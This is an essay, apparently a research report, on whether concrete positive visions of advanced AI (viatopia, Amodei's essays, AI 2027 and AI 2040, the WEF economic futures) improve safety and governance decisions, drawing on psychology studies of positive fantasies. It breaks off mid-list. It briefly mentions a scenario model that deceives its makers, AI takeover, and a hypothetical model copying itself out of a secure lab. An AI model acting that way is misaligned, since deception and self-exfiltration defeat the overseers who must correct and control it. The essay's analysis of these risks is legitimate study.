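# Do concrete positive visions of advanced AI improve safety and governance decisions?

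## The claim and how it could be tested

People who work on AI safety often complain that their field can describe the disasters it wants to prevent but has no comparable picture of success. Some of them conclude that researchers and officials would make better decisions now if they wrote down, in some detail, a good outcome they could plausibly reach.

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at preventing AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues goals nobody intended or because somebody misuses it. AI governance is the wider set of laws, company rules and international agreements that determine who may build and use such systems, and on what terms. In making decisions about safety and governance, a laboratory might delay the release of a model after a bad test result, or a legislature might require outside audits of the largest developers. A foundation with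 money for one research programme might choose between studying how models reason internally and studying how countries could verify a treaty. The hope is that a positive vision would give these decision-makers better options or help them choose better among the options they have.

The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *Viatopia* (2026) that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision" for what comes after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. The essay comes from Forethought, the research group where he works. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that AI companies are heading towards a vision that is "just a void", and admitted that he had no clue himself what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

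MacAskill thinks a positive vision matters because many huge problems will arrive at once, and someone has to rank them. In his view, solving whatever looks most urgent doesn't tell us whether AI should go faster, to cure diseases sooner, or slower, to leave time for building security and the ability to coordinate. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such visions on a forum for effective altruists, adds that describing a goal lets people reason backwards to the institutions that might produce it, and helps those who find constant talk of catastrophe paralysing to stay engaged. These are claims about how people behave, so evidence can bear on them.

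### Visions, scenarios, forecasts and plans

A positive vision describes a future state that its proponents want and think reachable. It is concrete when it names actors, institutions, stages and conditions that an observer could check, rather than only values. "AI should benefit everyone" is loosely a positive vision, but nobody could use it to choose between two bills. "Before AI does most expert work, inspectors from a treaty body can count the chips in every large data centre" is concrete, because an observer could ask who pays the inspectors and check whether they show up. Many visions lack a transition account, which explains how to get from the present to the desired state.

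Several other kinds of writing about the future resemble concrete positive visions. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), by Börjeson and colleagues, offers a widely used way to sort them by the question a user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how can a specific target be reached?

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, ideally with a probability. An exploratory scenario describes something that might happen, wanted or not, and organisations use it to test their plans. Visions, plans and backcasting all concern targets, and these terms are used more loosely. In *Crafting Sustainability Visions*, Iwaniec (2013) strictly separates the vision (a desirable state) from the path that leads to it, but notes that other researchers call the vision itself a "normative scenario". A plan sets out steps and who is responsible for each, and it needs little description of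 the end state. In backcasting, people first describe a desired future and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In one version that Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) describe in *Consolidating backcasting*, analysts first check whether the goal looks reachable without structural change. If it does, they write an ordinary plan instead.

Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, illustrate these differences. The group's *Our first project* introduced *AI 2027* as a "scenario forecast". The scenario starts in 2025, and by early 2027 AI has automated all coding, which sets off an explosive improvement of AI late that year. It then splits into two endings, one in which AI takes over and one that is a utopia of sorts. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which it introduces as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American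 and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

For example, a forecaster would give the probability that the two governments agree to that delay. An exploratory scenario might follow what happens to one laboratory if they agree and then one side cheats. A positive vision would describe who holds the chips, who inspects them and what people live on in a world where the delay has worked. A plan would set out what the negotiators should do next spring. Someone backcasting would start in 2040 and ask what must be in place by 2035, and then by 2030.

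*AI 2040* combines a vision with a plan, and coverage of it differed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented it as "a wish list, a positive vision", while Axios' *First look* (2026) had a headline about a "new warning". This makes the effect of positive visions harder to measure, because a busy official may see only the headline.

### Why a date will not do

These visions concern the medium term, which runs from now until society has adjusted to AI that does most expert work. Forecasters disagree too much about timing for a fixed span, such as "the next ten years", to identify this stage.

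In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field will follow by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after the essay, he hosted the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of that explosion above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in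 2027. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists within a year.

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from people dating different events. Automating AI research, matching every expert and automating the whole economy are separate milestones, and years could pass between them. But people also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. A vision of "a good 2035" would describe a world some years past superintelligence if Patel is right, but one still short of full automation on Erdil's median forecast. These worlds would need different institutions, so advice drawn from such a vision would be hard to use without first settling on a forecast.

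The medium term ends when society has adjusted, and none of these dates marks that point either. MacAskill pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that human decision-making and institutions do not speed up to match the technology. A country could have AI doing its expert work in 2030 and still be arguing about tax and voting rules in 2045. If the medium term is defined by stage, writers can tie a vision's conditions to events ("before AI does most expert work, there must be…"), and the vision stays usable when a forecaster changes his mind, as Patel did within a year.

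### From a text to an outcome

For a vision to improve the world through decisions, someone must write it, and a decision-maker must read it or hear about it from an adviser. The decision-maker must then consider a new option or rank the existing options differently. That change must lead to a different decision, and the decision must lead to a different outcome.

Suppose a legislator's aide is drafting a bill about transparency reports. The aide reads a vision in which independent inspectors have access to every large AI developer, and adds mandatory audits to the bill. The bill passes, auditors find a fault in a model before its release, and the developer fixes it. Once the vision is written, this sequence could fail at any of four steps. The aide may never see the vision, or may like it and change nothing. The aide may come to prefer audits, but the committee chair has already traded them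 away. Or the audits may become law but turn into a formality that takes good engineers away from better work. If each step succeeded half the time (an invented figure for illustration), one vision in sixteen would succeed at all four.

A vision can also affect decisions indirectly. It can change public opinion, which then influences legislators, or it can excite investors, whose money changes what laboratories can afford to do. These routes add steps between the vision and the decision, and the public and investors have interests of their own.

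Evidence about the chain comes at four levels, and studies seldom reach the last.

| Level of evidence | What an observer would record | In the case of the audit bill |
|---|---|---|
| Changed judgement | People rate or rank options differently after meeting the vision | Aides who read it rank audits higher than similar aides who did not |
| Changed decision | Someone with authority chooses differently | The bill includes audits, and the drafting history shows why |
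| Follow-up | Money, staff, projects or rules committed afterwards and traceable to the exercise | The state funds an audit office that cites the vision in its founding documents |
| Better outcome | The world is better by a standard fixed in advance | Fewer dangerous models reach the public |

Changed judgement is easy to measure, since an experimenter needs only some volunteers and an afternoon. But it is weak evidence of later effects, because an aide gives up nothing by ranking audits higher on a questionnaire. Follow-up is stronger evidence of influence because somebody has to pay for it, but it doesn't show benefit, since organisations often fund bad ideas.

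### What "improve" has to mean

The easiest mistake in testing the claim is to judge decisions by how closely they match the vision. Suppose a foundation's staff read a vision full of citizens' assemblies and then fund some. An evaluator who measures how closely the grants match the vision will report a success, whether or not the assemblies do any good.

MacAskill argues in his essay that utopianism has a bad record because people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found them obviously wrong. This is a reason not to judge decisions by how closely they match a vision, since the most faithful followers of a bad utopia would then score highest.

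"Improve" has to mean better by a standard fixed beforehand, without reference to the vision. For a forecast-like judgement, the standard could be accuracy. For a safety plan, it could be the share of known ways to fail that the plan covers, scored by reviewers who do not know which planners had read a vision. For a release decision, it might be the number of serious incidents in the following year, though luck affects that number so much that a pattern would show only across many decisions. The cases advocates care about most are the hardest to test, because nobody can yet observe how a grant made in 2026 affects the long-run future of civilisation. Any test of those cases has to use nearer-term measures and argue that they are connected to the long-run outcomes.

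Under a fixed standard, a vision can also count as helpful if its errors lead to better decisions. For example, an official might reject a vision after noticing that its inspectors would have no legal right of entry, and then draft a law to give them that right.

### Compared with what?

"Visions help" is an incomplete claim until someone names the alternative, and there are three worth naming.

Comparing people who are given a vision with people who are given none shows whether the vision has any effect, but this is an easy test to pass. People who spend two hours thinking about the future of AI may make better decisions than people who spend that time on email, regardless of which future they think about.

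Comparing a positive vision with a threat scenario of similar length and detail is more informative, because it isolates the effect of describing a future people want. Threat scenarios are also what readers in this field would most likely read instead. *What does success look like*, an essay posted on a forum for the field, matches current research agendas with the failures that motivate them: AI control with losing control of AI, and cybersecurity with the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are close to a suitable pair because the same group produced both, but *AI 2027* also has a hopeful ending and has had a year longer to become well known. Threat scenarios may also do harm. Rudolf and Florence, in an essay on what AI could do for people, worry that writing about catastrophe draws attention to the technology and so helps cause the catastrophe.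 Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who they say traced his interest in AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on it. If they are right, a vision could lead to better decisions than a threat scenario simply because it does less harm.

An ordinary plan is probably the hardest alternative for a vision to outperform. Like a vision, a good plan directs attention and identifies the next step, but it makes no promises about a distant society. This approach has a respectable philosophical basis in Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much merit in it but argues that it fails when everything changes at once. Similarly, by the check that Kishita and colleagues describe, a vision of a desired future is worthwhile when the goal requires structural change. We would then expect a vision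 to help little when a laboratory decides whether to delay a model by six weeks, and more when a government decides how people will earn a living once AI does most expert work.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving four groups of officials the same amount of time to read a vision, a threat scenario, a plan or something irrelevant, then having every group rank the same proposals against criteria set in advance. Real institutions rarely allow such experiments. Iwaniec, who built a visioning process with the city planners of Phoenix, Arizona, acknowledges that working in such settings rules out clean experimental designs, and that few studies evaluate visioning even though the field keeps calling for more visions.

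The remaining evidence comes mostly from observing organisations that chose to write visions, which makes it hard to tell whether the visions improved their decisions. Strong organisations have spare staff and secure budgets, which help them write visions and also do everything else well. A leader who has already decided on a change may also commission a vision to sell it, so the decision leads to the vision. Comparing an organisation with its own earlier record partly corrects for differences in strength between organisations, but it doesn't correct for visions commissioned to sell decisions already made.

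Workshops are the other source of confusion, because they could change later decisions even if everyone forgot the vision. Visions often come out of meetings where people who seldom talk spend a day or two together, and Iwaniec credits such meetings with building skills and creating a sense of ownership. Utrecht University's *Visioning and societal transformation* (2025), a guide for facilitators, says that a vision as a text or an image is "rarely that powerful" by itself and that the process around it deserves the attention. A researcher can partly control for this by running the same workshop with a threat scenario in place of the vision. But the guide's point also limits what workshop studies can establish about AI, because people who find *Viatopia* or *AI 2040* online see only the text.

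## What existing visions of advanced AI specify

An official who finds a vision online has to work from the text alone. Suppose she must decide whether to support a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Six components of a vision would bear on her choice:

1. The desired state. A chip ban might help if the aim is for democracies to set the terms on which AI spreads. It looks worse if the aim is for all countries to share AI equally.
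2. Its stage or date. A ban only helps until China makes enough good chips of its own, so she needs to know whether the critical years fall before then.
3. Who holds power. Somebody will control the chips that stay at home, and she may not like who it is.
4. The steps from here. A ban buys time, and someone has to have worked out how to spend it.
5. What people must refuse on the way. Any government that adopts the ban will hear requests for profitable exceptions.
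6. Signs of progress or failure. If Chinese laboratories catch up anyway, she should have decided beforehand that this counts against the policy.

### Five visions side by side

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how AI could improve health, mental health, government and work, and help poor countries. He turned to dangers and policies in *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (both 2026). For a World Economic Forum project, more than 150 economists, AI experts, novelists and others discussed what people would do once machines could do most work. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) summarises the six economic futures that resulted. The table also covers MacAskill's viatopia and the hopeful "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, which presents that ending as a possibility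 and not as a recommendation.

| Vision | Desired state | Stage or date | Who holds power | Steps from here | What to refuse | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Most diseases cured, poor countries catching up, democracy spreading | 5–10 years after "powerful AI" | A coalition of democracies | Secure the chip supply, build fast, share benefits with countries that join | Letting autocracies lead; forcing people to accept AI's benefits | Some numerical goals |
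| Amodei's 2026 essays | Much the same | The years around the arrival of powerful AI | Democratic governments, with limits on them and on AI companies | Mandatory testing, export controls, job support, taxes | Chip sales to China; mass surveillance and propaganda at home | Test results, incident reports, job data |
| Six economic futures | Six different economies | When AI can do most work | Differs between the six | Policies for each future | Excessive automation, in one of the six | A world economy ten times larger, in one of the six |
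| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Abundance, with superintelligence under human control | From late 2027 | A small committee of officials and executives | Shut down a suspect model, rebuild from safer ones, make a deal with China | Racing on with a model that deceives its makers | Evidence of deception |
| Viatopia | A society on track for a near-best future | The transition to superintelligence | Left open | Left to later essays | Committing to one ideal society | A threshold of expected value |

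Amodei is the most specific about what people would gain. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast. The next 50 to 100 years of biology would then take 5 to 10 years. He expects this to cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to 150. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

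Some of these goals are specific enough for an official to check with simple arithmetic. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year, which he writes would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from the $2,000 per person he gives for the region, ten years of such growth leads to about $12,400, roughly China's level, but five years leads only to about $5,000. The goal therefore needs the full decade, or longer if the population is also growing. Officials could also use such figures to recognize failure. If the region were growing at 6% a year several years after powerful AI arrived, it would be well off course.

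Amodei has no comparable picture of how people will earn a living. He believes that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system will stop making sense, and that nobody has done a good job of imagining its replacement. The Forum's participants tried to imagine one and split into two camps. One wanted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, so that people could spend their time as they liked. The other saw this as an admission of failure, because it rests on the assumption that most people have nothing of economic value to offer.

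The six futures reflect this split. *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022) sets out the main obstacle to each and a possible response. In a future where AI works alongside people, the obstacle is a tax system that favours automation, and the response is to change the taxes. In one where people keep moving into new jobs, those who lose their jobs are often the worst placed to take up new ones, so the response is retraining and a better safety net. In one where people live well without jobs, many may find life meaningless, and the suggested response is a basic income, perhaps with conditions such as education. A finance minister can't fully fund all of these from one budget. Russell and Susskind acknowledge that none of the six is "unambiguously achievable or desirable", so the set works better as a list of options than as a target.

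Russell and Susskind cited a survey in which computer scientists gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Many researchers now expect that to happen far sooner. A minister can still use the futures presented with that forecast, because they begin when AI can do most work, whenever that happens.

Two collections present exploratory scenarios without choosing one as a goal. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) looks ahead to 2030 and offers "no-regret" strategies, meaning actions that should help whichever future occurs. *Tomorrow's AI*, one of the projects in the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, has thirteen scenarios, some good and some bad, and invites readers to form their own view of which to pursue. Both collections could help someone test a plan.

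### Disagreements about power and the way there

These visions differ most over who should hold power. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to any country that supports the coalition. He expects this to require close cooperation between governments and private AI companies. He has an obvious interest in that arrangement, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. In his 2026 essays, he adds that governments should respect civil liberties, and that outsiders should watch AI companies closely because ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough. In the *AI 2027* ending, AI does what humans want, but a handful of people whom nobody elected for that role are in charge.

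The nonprofit Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* project describes two other futures. In the "Tool AI" future, people build advanced but controllable systems that speed up progress without replacing humans. In the "d/acc" future (for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), people spread technology widely and favour technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. A supporter of d/acc and a supporter of Amodei's coalition could easily vote differently on a bill to concentrate the country's best chips in one secure project.

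Such people often disagree more about facts than about ideals. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI will tolerate more concentrated power, while someone who mainly fears a permanent takeover by one group will want power spread out, even if that brings some chaos. Beliefs about whether attack or defence will be easier have a similar effect. If that's right, the two voters would make more progress by studying how well defences work than by comparing their ideal societies.

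The proposed next steps also depend on disputed facts. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because he expects authoritarian countries to carry on and sees no meaningful way to enforce a deal. He would instead deny those countries chips for a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully. The delay in *AI 2040* requires the kind of deal he rules out. Whether such a deal could be enforced depends largely on whether each side could detect cheating by the other, which engineers and diplomats can investigate now.

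In domestic policy, Amodei now wants independent testers to check the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block the release of models that fail. He also proposes insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Until recently, Anthropic asked mainly for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He attributes the change to evidence of danger, above all the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview, so that evidence influenced these proposals more than his hopeful 2024 essay did.

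Some visions specify what governments and developers should not do, though these limits are easier to state than to keep. Amodei would not sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. A related vision in *Mapping Positive Visions* goes further. Developers would build tutors and thinking aids and give up autonomous agents, so that humans keep making the decisions. According to Amodei, AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so they would have to abandon their current way of working.

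Most of these visions are weakest at specifying signs of failure. Amodei, for instance, expects that governments may need much tougher rules once AI is more like weaponisable nuclear material than like aeroplanes. Two officials could read the same test results and disagree about whether that point had been reached. They would do better with an observable condition, such as "a model copies itself out of a secure laboratory during testing", and an agreed response.

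### Visions of a destination and visions of a process

*Mapping Positive Visions* also groups more philosophical proposals into five overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a problem that its supporters have yet to solve.

- Abundance aligns incentives. AI makes everyone so rich that fighting over shares isn't worth the risk, and AI agents make it cheap to strike bargains. This fails for things like status, which stay scarce however rich people are, and for anyone whose wants have no limit.
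- Liberal pluralism. Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave. But somebody has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave the enforcer.
- Waypoint futures, including viatopia. People keep their options open until they understand better what to aim for. Making the world safe enough for this may itself require permanent decisions, for example about global government.
- Cosmic bargains. Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from AI systems that could take everything. People who can't read an AI's mind have little reason to trust its offer, and people who can read it could probably build an AI that shares their values and skip the bargain.
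- Preference extrapolation. AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, then acts on the answer. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Nobody could verify beforehand that the process does what its designers intended.

Some of these visions describe a particular end state. A cosmic bargain succeeds only if the parties reach the settlement and it holds. Others describe a process (a "generator," in the author's term) that should produce good outcomes without fixing what they are. Liberal pluralism succeeds if people can still change course, even if the resulting world would look strange to us. The difference matters most for irreversible decisions. Someone pursuing an end state may willingly close off other options to secure it, which someone protecting a process would consider a failure.

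The survey's main finding is that most visions don't explain how the world would reach the future they describe. A government that expects abundance to make conflict pointless one day still has a reason to seize what it can beforehand, and few visions explain what would prevent this. The survey describes this transition as the most dangerous period and the one in which today's decisions matter most.

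This finding fits the philosophical proposals better than it fits the wider writing on good futures. It is one author's reading of a literature that comes almost entirely from effective altruism, AI safety and neighbouring circles, and the survey mostly leaves out concrete descriptions of future societies. *AI 2040* and Amodei's 2026 essays do contain accounts of the transition, whatever their faults.

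The author also found that better tools for forecasting, negotiating and coordinating would help in nearly every cluster. A foundation could fund these tools without choosing a preferred vision, so at least some good decisions don't depend on having one.

### The case for viatopia

MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to both utopianism and piecemeal reform. He likens piecemeal reform to climbing by only ever stepping uphill, which can leave a climber stuck on a small hill when a much higher one stands across the valley. A viatopian looks for a good position from which to choose a destination later, as a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education keeps options open.

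MacAskill defines a good position by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which people want whatever their other goals. In the essay for Forethought, he offers a provisional list for societies that includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid wars and gain from trade. The list also includes conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

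A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, has a more exact definition. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If V* is the value of such an outcome and E[V] is a society's expected value, the society is a viatopia when

E[V] ≥ 0.5 × V*

If V* is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 55% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction has an expected value of 55, so it qualifies. A society certain to reach a pleasant but limited future worth 40 doesn't. Yet most people would be terrified to live in the first society, and it lacks the very low catastrophic risk on MacAskill's own list. For people who think value can't be measured on such a scale, he suggests another definition, which requires a very high chance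 of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. Both definitions rely on the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, so an official has no direct way to check whether a society qualifies.

A more practical weakness is that the list doesn't rank its items. MacAskill faulted piecemeal reform for failing to settle how fast AI should advance, but his list doesn't settle it either, because it includes both abundance and low risk, and the choice of speed trades one against the other. A piecemeal reformer would also want nearly everything on the list. The reformer and the viatopian would most likely disagree about something irreversible, such as letting the first company to reach an asteroid own it forever. The reformer might accept this to settle a dispute, while the viatopian would object that it closes off too many futures.

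A different objection is that nobody needs a new vision, because competitive markets plus redistribution would lead to a good outcome without anyone choosing it in advance. Governments would stop any single company from controlling superintelligence, tax activities that harm others, and share out the proceeds. The remaining task, which is hard but already known, would be to design competition and tax rules that still function when AI does most of the work.

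Economic theory supports part of this objection. According to the first welfare theorem, competitive markets without failures lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world where one person owns everything and eight billion people are miserable can also meet that condition. The second welfare theorem adds that, under further conditions, governments can reach any such outcome, including a fair one, by first transferring wealth and then letting people trade. But fairness then depends mostly on the transfer, and someone has to decide how large it should be and who receives it. That takes some picture of a good society, though a much thinner one than viatopia. The objection is a good reason to check whether existing institutions will scale before inventing new ones. It has less force if one company or country pulls far ahead, because then the markets aren't competitive.

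### The cost of detail

Amodei expected many of his details to be wrong, but included them because he thinks a concrete vision does more for discussion than a cautious and abstract one. Every added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a vision has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the probability that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. For an even chance that all ten come true, each would have to be about 93% likely.

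This makes detailed visions look worse than they are. If ten details are independent and each is 80% likely, eight will be right on average, and there is a 68% chance that at least eight will be. But details are seldom independent. Amodei's predictions about cancer, Alzheimer's and lifespan all rest on his assumption that AI speeds up biological discovery about tenfold. If ten details are each 80% likely overall but all depend on one assumption that is 85% likely, each has about a 94% chance when the assumption holds. The chance that all ten are right then rises from about 11% to about 46%, but there is also a 15% chance that all ten are wrong.

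These calculations treat the vision as a forecast, but people also use it as a target. A house matching an architect's detailed drawing would never appear by chance, but this is no objection to the drawing, because builders use it to make the house. Similarly, the chance that inspectors will one day count the chips in every large data centre depends partly on whether governments set out to make it happen. A target should be judged by whether people make better decisions by working towards it, including when they get only part of the way.

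A plan that needs all of its parts to succeed is usually less likely to work than any one of them. For Amodei's coalition to work, democracies must keep their lead in chips, use it to build AI safely, win over more countries, and leave their rivals with no better choice than to accept the offer. If these were independent and each 80% likely, the plan would succeed about 41% of the time. Partial success might be worse than never trying, since a coalition that races ahead but can't get its rivals to agree has intensified an arms race. His health goals, by contrast, are worth pursuing even if they are only partly met. Approving effective drugs faster would still be a good idea if people ended up living to 110 rather than 150.

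It also matters whether anyone can control a detail. Several of the visions in *Mapping Positive Visions* need defence to be cheaper than attack. Governments can fund research on defences, but they can't guarantee that defence will be cheaper. A mistaken detail does the most damage when people have based something permanent on it.

Before committing to a step, a decision-maker can remove a vision's details one at a time and see whether the step is still worth taking. For the official considering the chip ban, the case doesn't depend on a cure for Alzheimer's, but most of it depends on Amodei's claim that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips, so she should check that claim first.

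## How imagining success affects effort and coordination

A vision can describe a good goal and still leave its readers less inclined to work for it. Advocates of positive visions hope instead that picturing success will sustain people worn down by talk of catastrophe and lead separate organisations to work toward the same goal. Psychologists and management researchers have tested both ideas, but on job hunters, students and hospitals rather than on people who make decisions about AI.

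### Enjoying success too early

Expectations and positive fantasies are two ways of thinking positively about the future, and they seem to have opposite effects. An expectation is a judgement of how likely something is, based largely on past performance. A positive fantasy is a pleasant image of an idealised future, formed without considering obstacles or past performance. For example, a student has an expectation if she thinks she will probably find work because her marks are good, and a fantasy if she pictures herself in the corner office.

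Oettingen and Mayer (2002) argue in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* that fantasies lower effort because people enjoy the success in advance and so feel less need to earn it. People who imagine a smooth path also don't prepare for difficulties. They expect this only when a goal is hard to reach, since someone who pictures a slice of cake within arm's reach will simply take it. They also make an exception for choices between good options that are already available, such as two job offers. If they are right, fantasizing about success is less likely to harm a foundation's choice between two proposals than the work of the researcher who must then spend three years on the winning one.

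Researchers asked 83 male students in their last year at a Munich university how likely they were to find an adequate job. The students also reported how often they had positive and negative thoughts about starting work, and the researchers used the difference to measure how positive their fantasies were. Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of them. Among students with similar expectations, those with more positive fantasies had sent out fewer applications (a correlation of −0.40), received fewer offers (−0.39) and earned less (−0.29). Students with high expectations had received more offers (0.41) and earned more (0.33), although they had sent out no more applications than other students.

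A correlation of −0.39 means that fantasies account for about 15% of the differences in job offers that expectations leave unexplained. That is a lot for a few questions about daydreams, but the evidence is thin. More than half the students had dropped out of the study, and with only 40 left, the result for pay would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. The study also didn't assign the fantasies, so a student whose field was shrinking might have daydreamed for comfort and received few offers anyway. However, Oettingen and Mayer found a similar pattern among students with a crush on someone, students awaiting an exam, and patients recovering from a hip replacement.

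In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) assigned people what to imagine. In their first experiment, 164 women spent three minutes writing about themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. For three more minutes, half wrote about how good they looked and how much everyone admired them, while the other half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises as the body gets ready for effort, fell by about 1.7 points in the fantasy group and rose by about 0.2 in the other.

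In the second experiment, students who imagined winning a $200 essay prize felt less energetic than students who imagined things going badly. Pleasant thoughts might have lowered energy, or unpleasant thoughts might have raised it, so the third experiment compared students who imagined an ideal week with students who just wrote down their thoughts about the week ahead. The fantasy group felt less energetic right afterwards (2.27 against 3.00 on a five-point scale) and a week later reported coping less well. A fourth experiment found that fantasies lowered energy more when they were about a pressing need.

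These experiments are better evidence of cause than the study of graduates, but the effects on blood pressure are small, and most of the other measures are self-reports. In the experiment on the ideal week, 6 of the 23 people in the fantasy group did not return for the second session, compared with 3 of 26 in the other group.

*Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses* (Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) describes two other effects that may matter more than lower energy for decisions about AI. In one set of experiments, people who had positive fantasies preferred information favouring an option to information against it, which drew them into risky decisions. In another, people who imagined that a crisis such as hurricane damage had been resolved were less willing to give time or money to help. An official who has just read a glowing account of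 the diseases AI will cure might likewise skim test results that are reasons not to release a model. Nobody has tested this, and reading another person's essay about society differs from daydreaming about one's own success.

### Imagining the result or the work

Taylor, Pham and colleagues (1998) found in *Harnessing the Imagination* that imagining the process of reaching a goal helped people make progress towards it, but imagining having reached it, as self-help books recommend, did not. Pham and Taylor (1999) had first-year college students imagine good study habits, a good grade, or both for five to seven days before an exam, while another group only tracked its studying. Imagining good study habits led students to study more and get better grades, apparently because they planned better and worried less.

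This seems to conflict with Oettingen and Mayer's view that fantasies about the path can also lower effort. But in those fantasies everything goes smoothly, whereas Taylor's students rehearsed the tedious steps, such as sitting down with the textbook. A vision in which "governments then agree on inspections" includes a step but leaves out the tedious part. To rehearse that part, a diplomat would have to imagine the other side refusing access to a data centre, and then what to say next.

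Other evidence counts against a general warning about imagining success. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change* (Cole, Smith and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 comparisons between people who imagined a future action or outcome and people who didn't. On average, imagining helped by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and it helped more reliably when people imagined doing something especially well than when they imagined doing it badly. But people who imagine performing well may be practising, which is possible for a speech but hardly for governing a world with superintelligence.

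Imagining the work doesn't always help either. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports null results from two randomised trials, one with process imagery and one with outcome imagery. The participants in all these studies worked forwards from the present, so the results don't show whether planning backwards from the goal would do better.

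### Cheerful words and falling markets

Sevincer and colleagues also asked whether positive thinking could harm a whole economy. They scored 99 articles about the financial crisis from the front page of *USA Today*'s Money section, one for each week from August 2007 to June 2009. The higher an article scored on positive thinking about the future, the more the Dow Jones share index tended to fall by the following week. A score one standard deviation higher went with a change in the index 0.26 standard deviations lower (β = −0.26). After a month the link was weaker (β = −0.18) and could more easily be due to chance. They also scored all 21 inaugural addresses by American presidents from 1933 to 2009. More positive addresses preceded worse results for output and employment over the next four years (β = −0.55).

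It would be easy to cite this as proof that hopeful visions are bad for a country. But the score comes from a computer program that counts words:

score = (positive emotion − negative emotion) + (future tense − past tense)

The program calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to each of the four categories. The researchers then express each percentage as a number of standard deviations above or below the average text. A birthday card that is two standard deviations above average in positive emotion and average in the other three categories scores 2. A notice that the trains will be late gets the same score if it is equally high in future tense and average in the rest, though neither text describes a good future. A detailed account of treaty inspectors counting chips, written in the present tense and without emotional words, might score no higher than average.

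The score also doesn't separate expectations from fantasies. One high-scoring passage described the General Motors head's "unshakable belief that things will get better soon enough." This is an expectation by Oettingen and Mayer's definition, and the Munich graduates with high expectations tended to be more successful. Human raters judged half of the texts, and their ratings agreed well with the program's scores for the presidents' addresses (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for the newspaper articles (0.49).

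Even for tone and tense, the study can't establish a cause, as Sevincer and colleagues acknowledge. They found that earlier downturns didn't predict more positive language, which makes it less likely that bad times produce cheerful texts. But with only 21 addresses, a few presidents' luck with wars or oil prices could produce much of the pattern. The study provides almost no evidence that concrete visions harm or help an economy.

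### Adding the obstacles

If fantasies lower effort by hiding obstacles, people might do better by imagining success and then looking for what stands in the way. This technique is called mental contrasting, and psychologists often combine it with an if–then plan. Suppose the head of a small audit office wants outside testers to examine every large AI model before its release. She would take four steps:

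1. She names the wish, which should be difficult but feasible.
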